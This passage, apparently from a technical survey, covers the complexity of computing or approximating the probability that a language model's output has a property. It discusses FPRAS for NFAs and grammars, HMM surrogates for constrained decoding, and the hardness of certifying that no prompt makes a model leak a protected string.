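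Meel and de Colnet (2025), in *Towards practical FPRAS for #NFA*, apply the same rule to the samples. They put the states in a fixed order, and a string can enter the sample at q only from the first state in that order that can come immediately before q in a run on that string. Each string can therefore enter the sample through only one of its runs.

Earlier algorithms drew fresh samples at every state to keep them independent, and had to estimate the sizes of overlapping sets for every letter of every new sample. Meel and de Colnet instead add one letter to the existing samples. These samples are not independent, because two strings whose routes begin the same way tend to be included or excluded together. However, few pairs of strings share a long part of their routes, so the variance stays small enough for a reliable estimate.

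The table compares their algorithm with the first one and with the one in *A faster FPRAS for #NFA* (2023). It leaves out logarithmic and constant factors. The last column is for an NFA with m = 100 states, strings of length n = 100 and a relative error ε of 10%.

| Algorithm | Running time | Steps in this example |
|---|---|---|
| *#NFA admits an FPRAS* | n¹⁷m¹⁷/ε¹⁴ | 10⁸² |
| *A faster FPRAS for #NFA* | (n¹⁰m² + n⁶m³)/ε⁴ | 10²⁸ |
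| Meel and de Colnet | n²m³/ε² | 10¹² |

A trillion steps is feasible on ordinary hardware, although the missing factors could make the total much larger. Meel and de Colnet say that a practical implementation still needs work on data structures and engineering.

These algorithms count strings, but they can also estimate probabilities under an HMM. If the HMM draws its randomness from a tape of fair coin flips, as in Feng and Stiller's set-up, a larger NFA can read the tape, follow the HMM's moves and check the output at the same time. The property probability is the fraction of tapes that this NFA accepts. (This requires that the HMM's probabilities be whole multiples of some 1/2ᵏ.)

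A program can easily tell whether an NFA accepts any string of a given length by looking for a path of that length to an accepting state. But an easy test for zero does not guarantee an FPRAS, as the formulas with two variables per clause showed. Counting the strings of an NFA is a complete problem for spanL, the class of problems that count the different outputs of a nondeterministic machine with very little memory. Counting that machine's runs is easy, but removing the duplicate outputs makes exact counting hard. *From Alternation to FPRAS* (Hecher and Lanzinger, 2025) looks for a more general explanation of why such problems have an FPRAS. It defines a larger class in which every problem still has one, and shows that this class includes counting the strings of a context-free grammar.

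*#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (Meel and de Colnet, 2024) gives the FPRAS for grammars. Previous methods took quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. The new algorithm also keeps samples and gives each string a single derivation. For strings of length n, it first rewrites the grammar as a sequence of steps that combine sets of shorter strings, then rearranges the steps to limit how deeply they are nested. The rearrangement can square the number of steps.

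For strings of n tokens, with P steps remaining and an error of ε, the running time is proportional to n¹⁵P¹⁴/ε⁴. With 20 tokens, 100 steps and an error of 10%, this is about 3 × 10⁵¹, which is too many operations for any computer. The theorem settles a long-standing open question about which problems have an FPRAS, but it does not give a usable way to check outputs against an ambiguous grammar.

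### The most probable string

Finding an HMM's most probable string of a given length is NP-hard, although computing the probability of any one string is easy. *Parsing Inside-Out* proves the hardness result by a reduction from 3-SAT.

A simple version of the argument uses an HMM that picks one of a formula's clauses at random and outputs a random assignment that satisfies it. The HMM needs few states, because each state only has to record the clause, the current position in the assignment and whether the clause is satisfied yet. If all clauses have the same number of variables, an assignment's probability is proportional to the number of clauses it satisfies.

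In the earlier formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), six of the eight assignments satisfy each clause. An assignment that satisfies both clauses has probability ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 1/6 = 1/6, while one that satisfies only one has probability 1/12. In general, the most probable string satisfies as many clauses as possible, so finding it shows whether the formula is satisfiable.

Finding the most probable path through the hidden states is easy compared with finding the most probable string, because dynamic programming can keep only the best path to each state. The most probable string may get its probability from many moderately probable paths rather than from one especially probable path. *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models* (Lyngsø and Pedersen, 2001) proves that even approximating the probability of the most probable string to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

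### Does any string exceed a threshold?

Some automata read a given string instead of writing one. They change state at random after each token and end in an accepting state with some probability. This is a rough model of a system that reads a prompt, where acceptance means that the response has an unwanted property. For one string, the matrix product gives the acceptance probability quickly. But no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether there is a string with an acceptance probability above ½.

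*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) traces three proofs of this result, the first by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969. The question remains undecidable for one fixed automaton, according to *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024). The strings can be arbitrarily long and can lead to infinitely many different distributions over the states. If the strings had a maximum length, a program could try every one.

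*When is Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* (2018) notes that the problem is still undecidable in general with a margin of error around the threshold. This version is decidable if the number of runs per string grows at most polynomially with the string's length, but the exact version is undecidable even if that number grows only linearly.

By contrast, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two weighted automata give every string the same weight. If the automata have n₁ and n₂ states, running both on a string gives a list of n₁ + n₂ numbers, one per state, and the difference between the two final weights is a fixed linear function of this list. If the difference is zero for several lists, it is zero for every linear combination of them. The algorithm therefore extends strings one token at a time and keeps only those whose lists are not linear combinations of the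 lists already kept, so it keeps at most n₁ + n₂ strings.

*Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (2020) traces the method to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. The fastest versions it describes take about V × (n₁ + n₂)³ operations for a vocabulary of V tokens. If two automata differ, they differ on some string of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 tokens, which is 199 for two automata with 100 states each. No such bound helps with inequalities, because even if one weight is larger than another on several strings, it may not be larger for a combination that subtracts some of their lists from others. *Determinisation and Unambiguisation of Polynomially-Ambiguous Rational Weighted Automata* (2023) notes that it is undecidable whether one automaton's weight is at most the other's on every string.

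### The distance between two models

The total variation distance measures how much two HMMs differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one property. If the distance is 0.01, the probability of any property computed on one model is within 0.01 of its probability on the other.

Kiefer proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of hidden Markov models (HMMs), whether their distance exceeds a given threshold. In the proof, Kiefer constructs two HMMs from a probabilistic automaton so that their distance exceeds a known value exactly when the automaton accepts some string with probability above ½. Kiefer left open whether an algorithm can decide if the distance is at least the threshold.

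An algorithm can approximate the distance to any accuracy, but this is #P-hard if the error must be exponentially small, even when outputs have a maximum length. The property whose probability differs most between two models is the set of strings that are at least as probable under the first model as under the second. It is easy to check whether a given string belongs to this set, but there may be no small DFA that does so, in which case the product method cannot be used.

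The sum of squared differences is much easier to compute. Squaring P₁(x) − P₂(x) gives three terms. The sum of each term over all strings is the total weight of an automaton whose states are pairs of the original automata's states, and solving a linear system gives that weight. But the squared distance can be tiny even when two models never produce the same string. If each model chooses uniformly from its own million strings, the squared distance is 0.000002, while the total variation distance is 1.

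Sampling works well if an additive error is acceptable and outputs have a maximum length. Kiefer draws strings from both models and computes each string's probability under both. The distance is 1 minus the probability that a string from the first model is more probable under the second, minus the probability that a string from the second is at least as probable under the first. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, 87,641 strings from each model are enough. The procedure uses the hidden states only to compute string probabilities, so it also works for comparing an HMM with an autoregressive language model over the same tokens.

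## Can a simpler or specially trained model give the answer instead?

A simpler model can give an exact or nearly exact probability in polynomial time, but only the probability that its own output has the property. The language model's probability may be very different, and none of the methods below that researchers have run on real language models bounds the difference. Researchers use simpler models mainly to steer text towards a constraint, where a rough probability can be good enough.

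### Two sources of error

Let Q be the language model's property probability, Qₛ the surrogate's, and Q̂ the value that a program computes on the surrogate. Then

|Q̂ − Q| ≤ |Q̂ − Qₛ| + |Qₛ − Q|

If the surrogate is an HMM and a finite automaton checks the property, the algorithms in the previous section can make the first error zero or very small. The second error is at most the total variation distance between the two models.

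Developers fit a hidden Markov model (HMM) by sampling responses from the language model and adjusting the HMM to make those responses as probable as possible. This process, called distillation, lowers the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the language model to its probability under the HMM, averaged over the language model's responses.

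By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 this way requires a KL divergence of at most 0.0002 for the whole response, or one millionth per token for a 200-token response. At 0.1 per token, the total would be 20 and the bound would be above 3, which is useless because the distance never exceeds 1. The surrogate may still be accurate for a particular property if its errors don't affect that property.

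*On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Leland and Choi, 2025) proves that a small distance between the surrogate and the language model does not limit the relative error or the error in conditional probabilities. If the language model leaks a password once in a million responses and the surrogate never does, the distance can be as small as 10⁻⁶. If the language model writes a warning in one response in a thousand and always refuses the request after it, a surrogate that always complies after the warning can still be within 0.001 of the language model.

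Sampling 18,445 responses from the language model itself is simpler than using a surrogate for estimating the probability of a single property with an additive error of 0.01. A surrogate is more useful when a program needs many probabilities. For example, steering a 64-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes 3.2 million continuation probabilities, one for every candidate token at every position.

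### Steering with a hidden Markov model

The usual steering rule takes the exact formula for constrained sampling and replaces the language model's continuation probability with the HMM's:

chance of choosing token a ∝ P(a | prefix) × P_HMM(property | prefix, a)

Suppose the language model gives tokens A and B equal probability, and its true probability of going on to meet the constraint is 0.2 after A and 0.1 after B. Exact conditioning would choose A two-thirds of the time. If the HMM's estimates are instead 0.1 and 0.3, the program chooses A a quarter of the time. Every finished text still meets the constraint, because the HMM's estimate is zero wherever no valid completion exists, so meeting the constraint every time is not evidence that the probabilities are right.

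*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which pairs a distilled hidden Markov model (HMM) with a deterministic finite automaton that encodes the constraint. A 2-billion-parameter HMM guiding the 7-billion-parameter language model TULU2 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting and continuing text under logical constraints.

The HMM has 32,768 hidden states, according to slides from UCLA. Computing the constraint's probability takes time proportional to n × m × h², where n is the number of tokens, m is the number of edges in the DFA, and h is the number of hidden states in the HMM. The number of hidden states also limits how much the text so far can influence the HMM's predictions, because a hidden state with 32,768 (2¹⁵) possible values can carry at most 15 bits of information about that text.

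### NFA-LM

Some constraints have a small NFA but need an exponentially larger DFA, which makes Ctrl-G impractical for them. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) presents NFA-LM, which works with the NFA directly by adapting the FPRAS for counting the strings an NFA accepts.

NFA-LM first distils an HMM, with 128 hidden states in the experiments. Before generating any text, it works backwards from the last position. For each pair of an NFA state and a hidden state, it stores a random sample of the endings that the NFA accepts from that state. An ending's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its probability under the HMM. As in the FPRAS, each ending counts only once. Dividing the number of stored endings by the sampling rate estimates the HMM's continuation probability.

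During generation, the program finds the NFA states that the text so far can reach, merges their samples without duplicates and estimates the continuation probability for every candidate token. Sun and Meel prove that, for any given text, all these estimates are within a relative error ε of the HMM's exact values with high probability. For a vocabulary of V tokens, n positions, m NFA states and h hidden states, the running time is at most proportional to

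V × n² × m³ × h² / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 128 hidden states to Ctrl-G's 32,768 would multiply this by 65,536. The smaller HMM saves a great deal of computation, but its hidden state carries at most 7 bits about the past, so it is probably a poorer copy of the language model.

Sun and Meel tested NFA-LM on 500 instances from families of constraints that are hard for DFAs. One family requires at least one keyword from a list of up to 20 to appear on both sides of a separator such as "and". An NFA can guess the keyword, so its size grows in proportion to the number of keywords. A DFA has to record every keyword that appears before the separator, which takes about a million states for 20 keywords.

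Outputs had up to 64 tokens, and each method had 256 seconds per instance. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-2B and then Gemma-4-E2B, two small open-weight models. XGrammar blocks tokens that would break the constraint and does nothing else. The quality score is GPT-5.6 Luna's average rating, from 1 to 4, of the outputs that met the constraint.

| Method | Constraints met, out of 500 | Average seconds | Quality |
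|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 190 / 227 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.89 / 2.70 |
| XGrammar | 500 / 500 | 2.8 / 2.5 | 1.75 / 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 226 / 217 | 152.6 / 155.6 | 2.58 / 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 500 / 500 | 27.7 / 28.5 | 2.44 / 2.48 |

Ctrl-G ran out of time or memory mostly on the larger constraints, and its quality scores cover only the instances it finished. XGrammar also met every constraint and took about a tenth of NFA-LM's time. But in one example it repeated the word "end" 46 times and met the constraint only near the length limit, while NFA-LM wrote a natural sentence.

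Sun and Meel compared NFA-LM's estimates with exact values for the HMM in their Gemma experiments. The exact calculation finished in time for only 232 of the 500 instances. On those, the worst relative error was 0.00315, far below the tolerance of 0.1. The error on the other 268, which may include the hardest instances, is unknown.

Another theorem bounds the total variation distance between NFA-LM's output distribution and the one the same steering rule would produce with exact HMM probabilities. The bound is nε, where n is the number of tokens and ε is the tolerance. With 64 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is 6.4, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require a tolerance of about 0.0016 and, by the running-time formula, about 4,000 times as much computation. If every estimate were as accurate as the worst one in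 the test, the distance would be at most about 0.2.

All these guarantees concern the HMM and, as Sun and Meel acknowledge, do not bound how far it is from the language model. If NFA-LM estimates a continuation probability of 1%, the HMM's true value is very probably between 0.9% and 1.1%, but Gemma's could be any value.

### Correcting the surrogate with the language model

Because the language model can score any finished text, a program can correct for the HMM's errors. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with sequential Monte Carlo, a form of importance sampling that adjusts the weights as the text grows. The program extends each of a set of partial texts, or particles, one token at a time, using a distribution guided by the HMM and an automaton. After each step, it weights the particles to correct for the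 difference between this distribution and the target. It then draws a new set in which high-weight particles tend to appear several times and low-weight ones tend to disappear.

As the number of particles grows, the results approach the language model's own distribution over valid texts, provided that the HMM does not rule out any text the language model could write. The product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of Q(p). A poor HMM therefore increases the number of particles needed but does not make the answer permanently wrong. As with other importance sampling, a run with too few particles can miss an important kind of output and still look precise.

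The reweighting also removes the double counting of texts with several accepting runs, so it is safe to pair the HMM directly with an NFA. Dang and colleagues tested their method on function calls, database queries and sentences with required keywords. It converged with far fewer particles than a method that only blocked invalid tokens.

### Nested structures

Formats such as JSON and SQL allow brackets nested to any depth, and a DFA cannot check that they all match. A deterministic pushdown automaton can, because it is a DFA with a stack, a pile of symbols that it changes only at the top. It can add a symbol for each opening bracket and remove it at the matching closing bracket.

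Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, compute the exact probability that an HMM will satisfy such an automaton, given the text so far. Their program, PASTA-G, splits the problem at the point where the top symbol leaves the stack. Suppose two brackets are open, four tokens remain, and each token is an opening or closing bracket with probability ½. The inner bracket closes after one token with probability ½, or after three with probability ⅛. The outer bracket must then close on the last token, with three tokens left in the first case and one in the second, so the total probability is ½ × ⅛ + ⅛ × ½ = ⅛.

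For an HMM, the program also sums over the hidden state at the split. It computes the probabilities for single stack symbols once, starting with the shortest durations, and combines them for whatever stack the text has produced. This takes polynomial time. Ctrl-G would need a DFA with a separate state for every possible stack, which means about two million states for two kinds of bracket and stacks of up to 20 symbols.

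The grammars that these automata recognise are unambiguous, so Marzouk and de La Higuera's method could already compute such a probability for an HMM's whole output. Scribner and colleagues add a stored table that makes it practical to recompute the probability after every token.

The surrogate's own error can be especially large for nested structures. Suppose a language model always writes 20 brackets that balance. An HMM with one hidden state, fitted to this output, would learn only that half the brackets are closing ones. Of the 2²⁰ possible sequences, 16,796 balance, so the exact probability of a balanced output is 1.6% under the HMM and 100% under the language model. More hidden states would help, but an HMM that tracked two kinds of bracket at any depth up to 20 would need a state for each possible sequence of unclosed brackets, about two million in all.

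### Properties that only a classifier can judge

For a property such as toxicity, there is no automaton to pair with an HMM. Ahmed and colleagues approximate both the language model and the classifier around a sampled text. For each likely next token, their program samples a continuation using a second model. The program then gives each position an independent distribution over tokens, based on the rest of the sample.

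Because the positions are independent, the program can calculate the exact average embedding of all possible texts. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a text inside the classifier. The program then treats the classifier as a straight-line function near the sample. If the classifier scores the sample at 0.30 and its gradient implies a drop of 0.05 at the average embedding, the program estimates a continuation probability of 0.25.

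The method needs one sample and one run of the classifier for each candidate token. In tests of toxicity, sentiment and topic, the steered outputs had the required attribute more than 95% of the time. The method is much less reliable for estimating probabilities. Texts unlike the sample barely affect the estimate, even if the language model often writes them, and the straight-line approximation can give values below 0 or above 1.

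### From a transformer to a weighted automaton

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) derives a surrogate from the function that a transformer with a single attention layer computes. It first rewrites the layer as an RNN. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each token so far. An RNN can do the same by storing the total weight and the running average. If tokens with a total weight of 3 come before a token with weight 1, the new average is ¾ of the old one plus ¼ of the new token's vector. Since the weights depend on the final token, the RNN must either be given that token in advance or keep a separate average for each possible final token.

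The next step turns the RNN into a weighted automaton. It uses only the number that the RNN assigns to each string, which Agarwal and colleagues arrange in a Hankel matrix. Each row of this matrix stands for a beginning, each column for an ending, and each entry is the number for the two joined together. Suppose a model writes *a* or stops with probability ½ each time. The corner of its matrix, with string probabilities as entries, is:

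| Beginning | Ending: empty | Ending: *a* | Ending: *aa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| *a* | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| *aa* | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |

Every row is half the one above, so the matrix has rank 1, and an automaton with one state can reproduce it. An automaton with r states always gives a matrix of rank at most r, because each entry is the dot product of r numbers that depend on the beginning and r numbers that depend on the ending. Conversely, any function whose Hankel matrix has rank r has an automaton with r states.

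The full matrix is infinite, so Agarwal and colleagues keep only beginnings and endings of up to θ tokens. They then extract an automaton with a chosen number of states using singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the closest matrix of a given rank. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are about V^θ beginnings and as many endings, so the matrix has about V^(2θ) entries. For V = 50,000, that is 2.5 billion entries when θ = 1 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ when θ = 2. The method also needs another matrix of the same size for each token.

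The error in the resulting automaton has three parts: the RNN's distance from the target distribution, the automaton's distance from the RNN on strings of up to θ tokens, and twice the target's probability of longer strings. To keep the last part small for 200-token responses, θ would have to be about 200. The automaton's distance from the RNN can be large even when the error on each string is tiny, because those errors add up over about V^θ strings.

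Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer because the matrix is too large. They suggest looking for randomised methods that avoid building the whole matrix. This could work if the matrix has low rank, since a few well-chosen rows and columns would then determine the rest.

### Testing whether a model matches an automaton

However someone obtains an automaton, a tester can check it against samples from the language model. Agarwal and colleagues design an identity test for this that needs the model's outputs but not its probabilities. The test measures the difference in ℓ₁ distance, which is twice the total variation distance. For a tolerance ε, it finds a length θ that the automaton's outputs exceed with probability below ε/3. It rejects the automaton if more than ε/3 of the model's samples are longer than θ. Otherwise, it compares the shorter samples with the automaton,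 using a standard test for finite sets.

If k is the number of strings of up to θ tokens and δ is the allowed chance of error, the number of samples is proportional to

√k / ε² + (k / log k) × log(1/δ)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, k is about 2.5 billion, and the second term alone exceeds 100 million samples before constant factors. For outputs of up to 20 tokens, the second term exceeds 10⁹¹ samples.

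Their theorem also states that the method accepts every distance below ε and rejects every distance above it. As with thresholds on Q(p), no fixed number of samples can do this without a gap between the two cases. The finite test that the method calls has such a gap, because it accepts distances below ε/3 and rejects distances above ε. The proof does not show that the method answers correctly for distances between ε/3 and ε.

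The test needs so many samples partly because it does not use the model's probabilities. Kiefer's sampling method uses them and needs only 87,641 strings per model for an error of 0.01, regardless of the vocabulary.

### What compact models cannot represent

Training a larger autoregressive model does not remove the difficulty in general. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2020) studies a distribution over strings that consist of a logical formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A program can easily calculate the relative probability of any complete string, since it only has to check the assignment. But computing the probability of the first bit after a formula can require finding out whether the formula has a satisfying assignment in which that bit is 1.

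An autoregressive model whose parameters and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the string cannot represent this distribution, no matter how much data and computation go into training it. This result assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with the help of a polynomial-size data file for each input length. The trained parameters correspond to the data file. The assumption implies P ≠ NP, and if it were false, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

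Under the same assumption, Lin and colleagues prove that for some distributions no such model can even approximate all next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. This remains true if the model can use randomness and if every string has positive probability.

Some model families escape these limits, but each has a drawback. An energy-based model scores whole strings without requiring the scores to add up to 1, but it is hard to sample from. A lookup table can store any distribution over strings up to a given length, but its size grows exponentially with that length. A model with hidden intermediate text is compact and easy to sample from, but finding the probability of its visible output requires summing over all the possible hidden texts. The same sum makes it hard to find the probability of an answer after a chain of thought.

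### Training a model to satisfy the property

A developer could also train a new model to write only outputs with the property, in the same proportions as the original model. The developer could then compute Q(p) from any one of these outputs by scoring it once with each model and dividing the original model's probability by the new model's.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that, unless P = NP, an efficient autoregressive model of this kind does not always exist. Their original model writes a 3-SAT formula and then a random assignment, and the required property is that the assignment satisfies the formula. The conditioned model would give a formula positive probability exactly when it is satisfiable, so computing that probability would solve 3-SAT. The proof only has to assume P ≠ NP because the conditioned model must be one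 program with fixed parameters for all lengths, whereas Lin and colleagues allow new parameters for each length.

The same construction limits networks that predict continuation probabilities, because a network that could estimate these probabilities just after the formula to within a guaranteed relative error would also solve 3-SAT. If the network's parameters can grow polynomially with the input length, ruling it out requires Lin and colleagues' stronger assumption.

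Blocking forbidden words during generation is easy, but it gives a different distribution from conditioning the model on avoiding them. If the forbidden word is "malaria", the conditioned model would write fewer openings about mosquitoes, because they often lead to that word. Blocking the word when it comes up leaves those openings as common as before. Exact conditioning is easy in some cases, such as a required opening, or an automaton constraint on a model that looks only at the last few tokens.

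Kim and colleagues therefore train a model to come close to the conditioned distribution, then discard any output that lacks the property. They prove that

KL(ideal, trained) = KL(ideal, final output) − ln(acceptance rate)

where KL(ideal, …) is the divergence of a distribution from the ideal one. Since neither term on the right can be negative, a divergence of 2.3 for the trained model guarantees that at least 10% of its outputs pass, and that the final distribution's divergence is no more than 2.3. The acceptance rate is the trained model's own property probability. To recover the original model's, a tester can use importance sampling with the trained model as the proposal.

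### The hardness of finding a tractable surrogate

The remaining option is a surrogate that only approximates the target distribution but can compute marginals, which are the probabilities of any chosen tokens with the others left unspecified. Leland and Choi prove that constructing such a surrogate is NP-hard for arbitrary distributions, even if its total variation distance from the target is allowed to be anything below ¼.

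Their proof takes a formula and adds a variable Y. If Y is true, the other variables must satisfy the formula. If Y is false, they must all be true. The target distribution chooses uniformly among the assignments that meet these rules. If N assignments satisfy the formula, then

P(Y is true) = N / (N + 1)

This quantity is 0 for an unsatisfiable formula and at least ½ for a satisfiable one, so a surrogate accurate to within ¼ could be used to determine whether the formula is satisfiable. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can build such a surrogate for every distribution.

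Leland and Choi prove, without any unproved assumption, a limit on surrogates that must also make the most probable assignment easy to find. The limit applies to probabilistic circuits, which calculate probabilities through a network of sums and products and include HMMs as a special case. They construct distributions that have a small circuit whose marginals are easy to compute. But any circuit in the standard class that also makes the most probable assignment easy to find needs exponential size to approximate these distributions to within about 1/16.

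The NP-hardness result does not carry over directly to language models, because its target distribution can itself be hard to sample from, whereas a tester could sample a language model a few times and estimate the probability that Y is true to within ¼. A cryptographic argument covers language models. Suppose a model writes a row of random bits and then a hash of them, using a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Each forward pass is easy. Given a hash, anyone with a surrogate that computes marginals could fix the hash tokens and sample the earlier bits one at a time. If the surrogate were within ¼ of the model, the sampled bits would produce the right hash at least half the time. So if such functions exist, which is an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP, no efficient method can build an accurate surrogate with easy marginals for every autoregressive model.

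## What does a guarantee over every prompt cost?

Anyone can confirm that a prompt leaks by running the model on it once. Proving that no prompt in a domain leaks is much harder. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, and some safe models have no short proof of safety unless NP = co-NP. If the guarantee allows a small leak probability, checking it combines the search over prompts with the sum that makes Q(p) hard to compute. Exact guarantees are feasible for small prompt domains and for a few restricted kinds of model.

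### Proving a leak and proving its absence

Feng and Stiller start with greedy decoding, where each prompt has one output. They build a model that interprets its prompt as an assignment to the variables of a logical formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model outputs a protected string. Otherwise it outputs a harmless one. For the earlier formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), the model outputs the protected string on the prompts 010, 011, 101 and 111, and the harmless one on the other four.

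A leaking prompt exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Certifying that no prompt leaks means showing that the formula is unsatisfiable, which is co-NP-complete. If every safe model had a short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, and NP would equal co-NP. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal, though nobody has ruled it out. Even a developer who had unlimited computing power and knew that a model was safe might therefore have no short proof to show a regulator, because one may not exist.

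The theorem leaves open which safe models lack short proofs. In a side experiment, Feng and Stiller ran a standard SAT solver on 404 formulas. With a limit of one million conflicts, or dead ends in the search, the solver found a solution for all 100 satisfiable formulas but left 46 others unfinished. With 300 times that limit, it proved that 44 of those 46 were unsatisfiable but could not settle the other two. All 46 came from two families known to be hard for this kind of solver to refute. One of these families, the pigeonhole formulas, has short refutations in a different proof system, so a long search by one program is weak evidence that no short proof exists.

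The same hardness holds for one of Feng and Stiller's fixed, idealised transformers. Each prompt contains a formula followed by an assignment, and the prompt domain includes every possible assignment for one given formula.

Verifying simpler networks is just as hard in this sense. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking several properties of ReLU networks, including resistance to inversion and one kind of fairness, is co-NP-complete. The units in these networks pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

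### Allowing a small leak probability

Under sampling, the guarantee is that Q(p) is at most some threshold τ for every prompt p. In Feng and Stiller's proof, the prompt sets some of the formula's variables and coin flips set the rest. In the example, suppose the prompt sets x₁ and x₂ and a coin flip sets x₃.

| Prompt | Leaks if x₃ = 0 | Leaks if x₃ = 1 | Leak probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | no | no | 0 |
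| 01 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 10 | no | yes | 0.5 |
| 11 | no | yes | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the prompt 01 breaks the guarantee. If the prompt 10 leaks in one run, its leak probability must be above zero, but the guarantee allows that. When there are many coin flips, checking whether a prompt exceeds the threshold is PP-complete, even if we already know which prompt is worst. Certification combines this counting problem with a search over prompts, which makes it complete for co-NPᴾᴾ for every fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

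At a threshold of zero, one leaking run disproves the guarantee, and the problem is again co-NP-complete. Tolerating some risk therefore gives a weaker guarantee that is harder to certify in the worst case.

A gap around the threshold makes exact counting unnecessary, but someone still has to search for a violating prompt. Suppose we know that either some prompt leaks with probability above 0.55 or every prompt leaks with probability below 0.45. Given a suspect prompt, Feng and Stiller's checker draws 400 responses and sees whether more than half of them leak. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is wrong at most 13.5% of the time, and more samples quickly reduce that figure. Deciding whether a violating prompt exists is complete for the gap version of MA, a class named after Merlin, a prover with unlimited computing power, and Arthur, who checks Merlin's proof with an efficient randomized algorithm.

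Without Merlin, a tester could sample responses to every prompt. For 4,096 prompts with this gap, the tester would need 2,263 responses per prompt, or about 9.3 million in total, to have 95% confidence in all the verdicts together. The number per prompt grows only with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so it rises to about 44,000 for all 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, but there are about 10⁹⁴ such prompts. BEAVER's statistical bounds avoid the need to sample every prompt by describing how often a random prompt is risky, but they give little information about the worst prompt.

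### Randomness in one final draw

Counting is also unnecessary if the model's only randomness is one final draw from a computed table, because a program can then read Q(p) from the table. A violating prompt is again a short disproof, so certification is in co-NP for any threshold.

Checking a guarantee over every prompt remains co-NP-complete in general, because the calculation that produces the table of probabilities can check a logical formula. The table must also contain the probabilities that the sampler uses. If the software rounds a probability just above one half down to exactly one half, the exact probability violates a threshold of one half, but the one used for sampling does not.

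The search over prompts can be small too. If users can only add up to k tokens to a fixed prompt, a program can try every addition under greedy decoding. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would try about 2.5 billion prompts for k = 2 and 125 trillion for k = 3. The search counts as polynomial time for any fixed k.

### One attention head that sees the whole prompt

Searching all prompts does not always mean trying them one by one. Feng and Stiller find an exact method for a restricted transformer that chooses between two answers, "leak" and "safe". Its last layer has one attention head, which computes a weighted average over all positions in the prompt. If position i has weight wᵢ and value vᵢ, the model leaks when

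β + (Σ wᵢvᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ) > 0

where β is a constant. The weights are positive, so multiplying through by their sum gives an equivalent condition with one separate term for each position:

Σ wᵢ(vᵢ + β) > 0

Suppose β is −0.5, so the model leaks when the weighted average exceeds 0.5. A fixed opening token has weight 4 and value 0.3, so it contributes 4 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.8. Every other position holds either *a*, with weight 1 and value 0.2, or *b*, with weight 2 and value 0.6. Each *a* contributes −0.3 and each *b* contributes 0.2, so the worst prompt uses *b* everywhere. With three free positions, that prompt's contributions add up to −0.2, so none of the eight possible prompts leaks. With five, they add up to 0.2, so at least one of the 32 possible prompts leaks.

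The method also works if earlier layers mix information between nearby tokens. If the model has D layers and each of the earlier ones takes input from a window of w tokens, the term for a position depends on the last R = 1 + (D − 1)(w − 1) tokens. A program moves through the prompt position by position and stores, for each possible sequence of the last R − 1 tokens, the largest total that any prompt with that ending can reach. The same dynamic programming makes Markov chains easy, but here it takes a maximum instead of a sum. The program repeats the calculation for each possible ending of the whole prompt, because the head's weights depend on that ending. If a finite automaton defines the prompt domain, the program also tracks the automaton's state.

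The running time is polynomial if the vocabulary is fixed and R grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. Even then, the number of sequences is impractically large for ordinary vocabularies. Two local layers with windows of three tokens give R = 5, and 50,000 tokens form about 3 × 10²³ sequences of that length. A model that reads bytes has about 10¹² such sequences. The method also requires that no feed-forward or normalisation layer follow the final head, but ordinary language models have such layers there.

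### How hardness returns

With two heads in the last layer, the condition has two fractions with different denominators. Clearing the denominators multiplies sums together, so the best token at one position depends on the tokens at other positions. Exact certification then becomes co-NP-complete, by a reduction from the Partition problem. The reduction relies on prompts whose scores lie extremely close to the cutoff. If the number of heads is fixed and the worst score is known to be clearly above or below the cutoff, certification can again be done in polynomial time.

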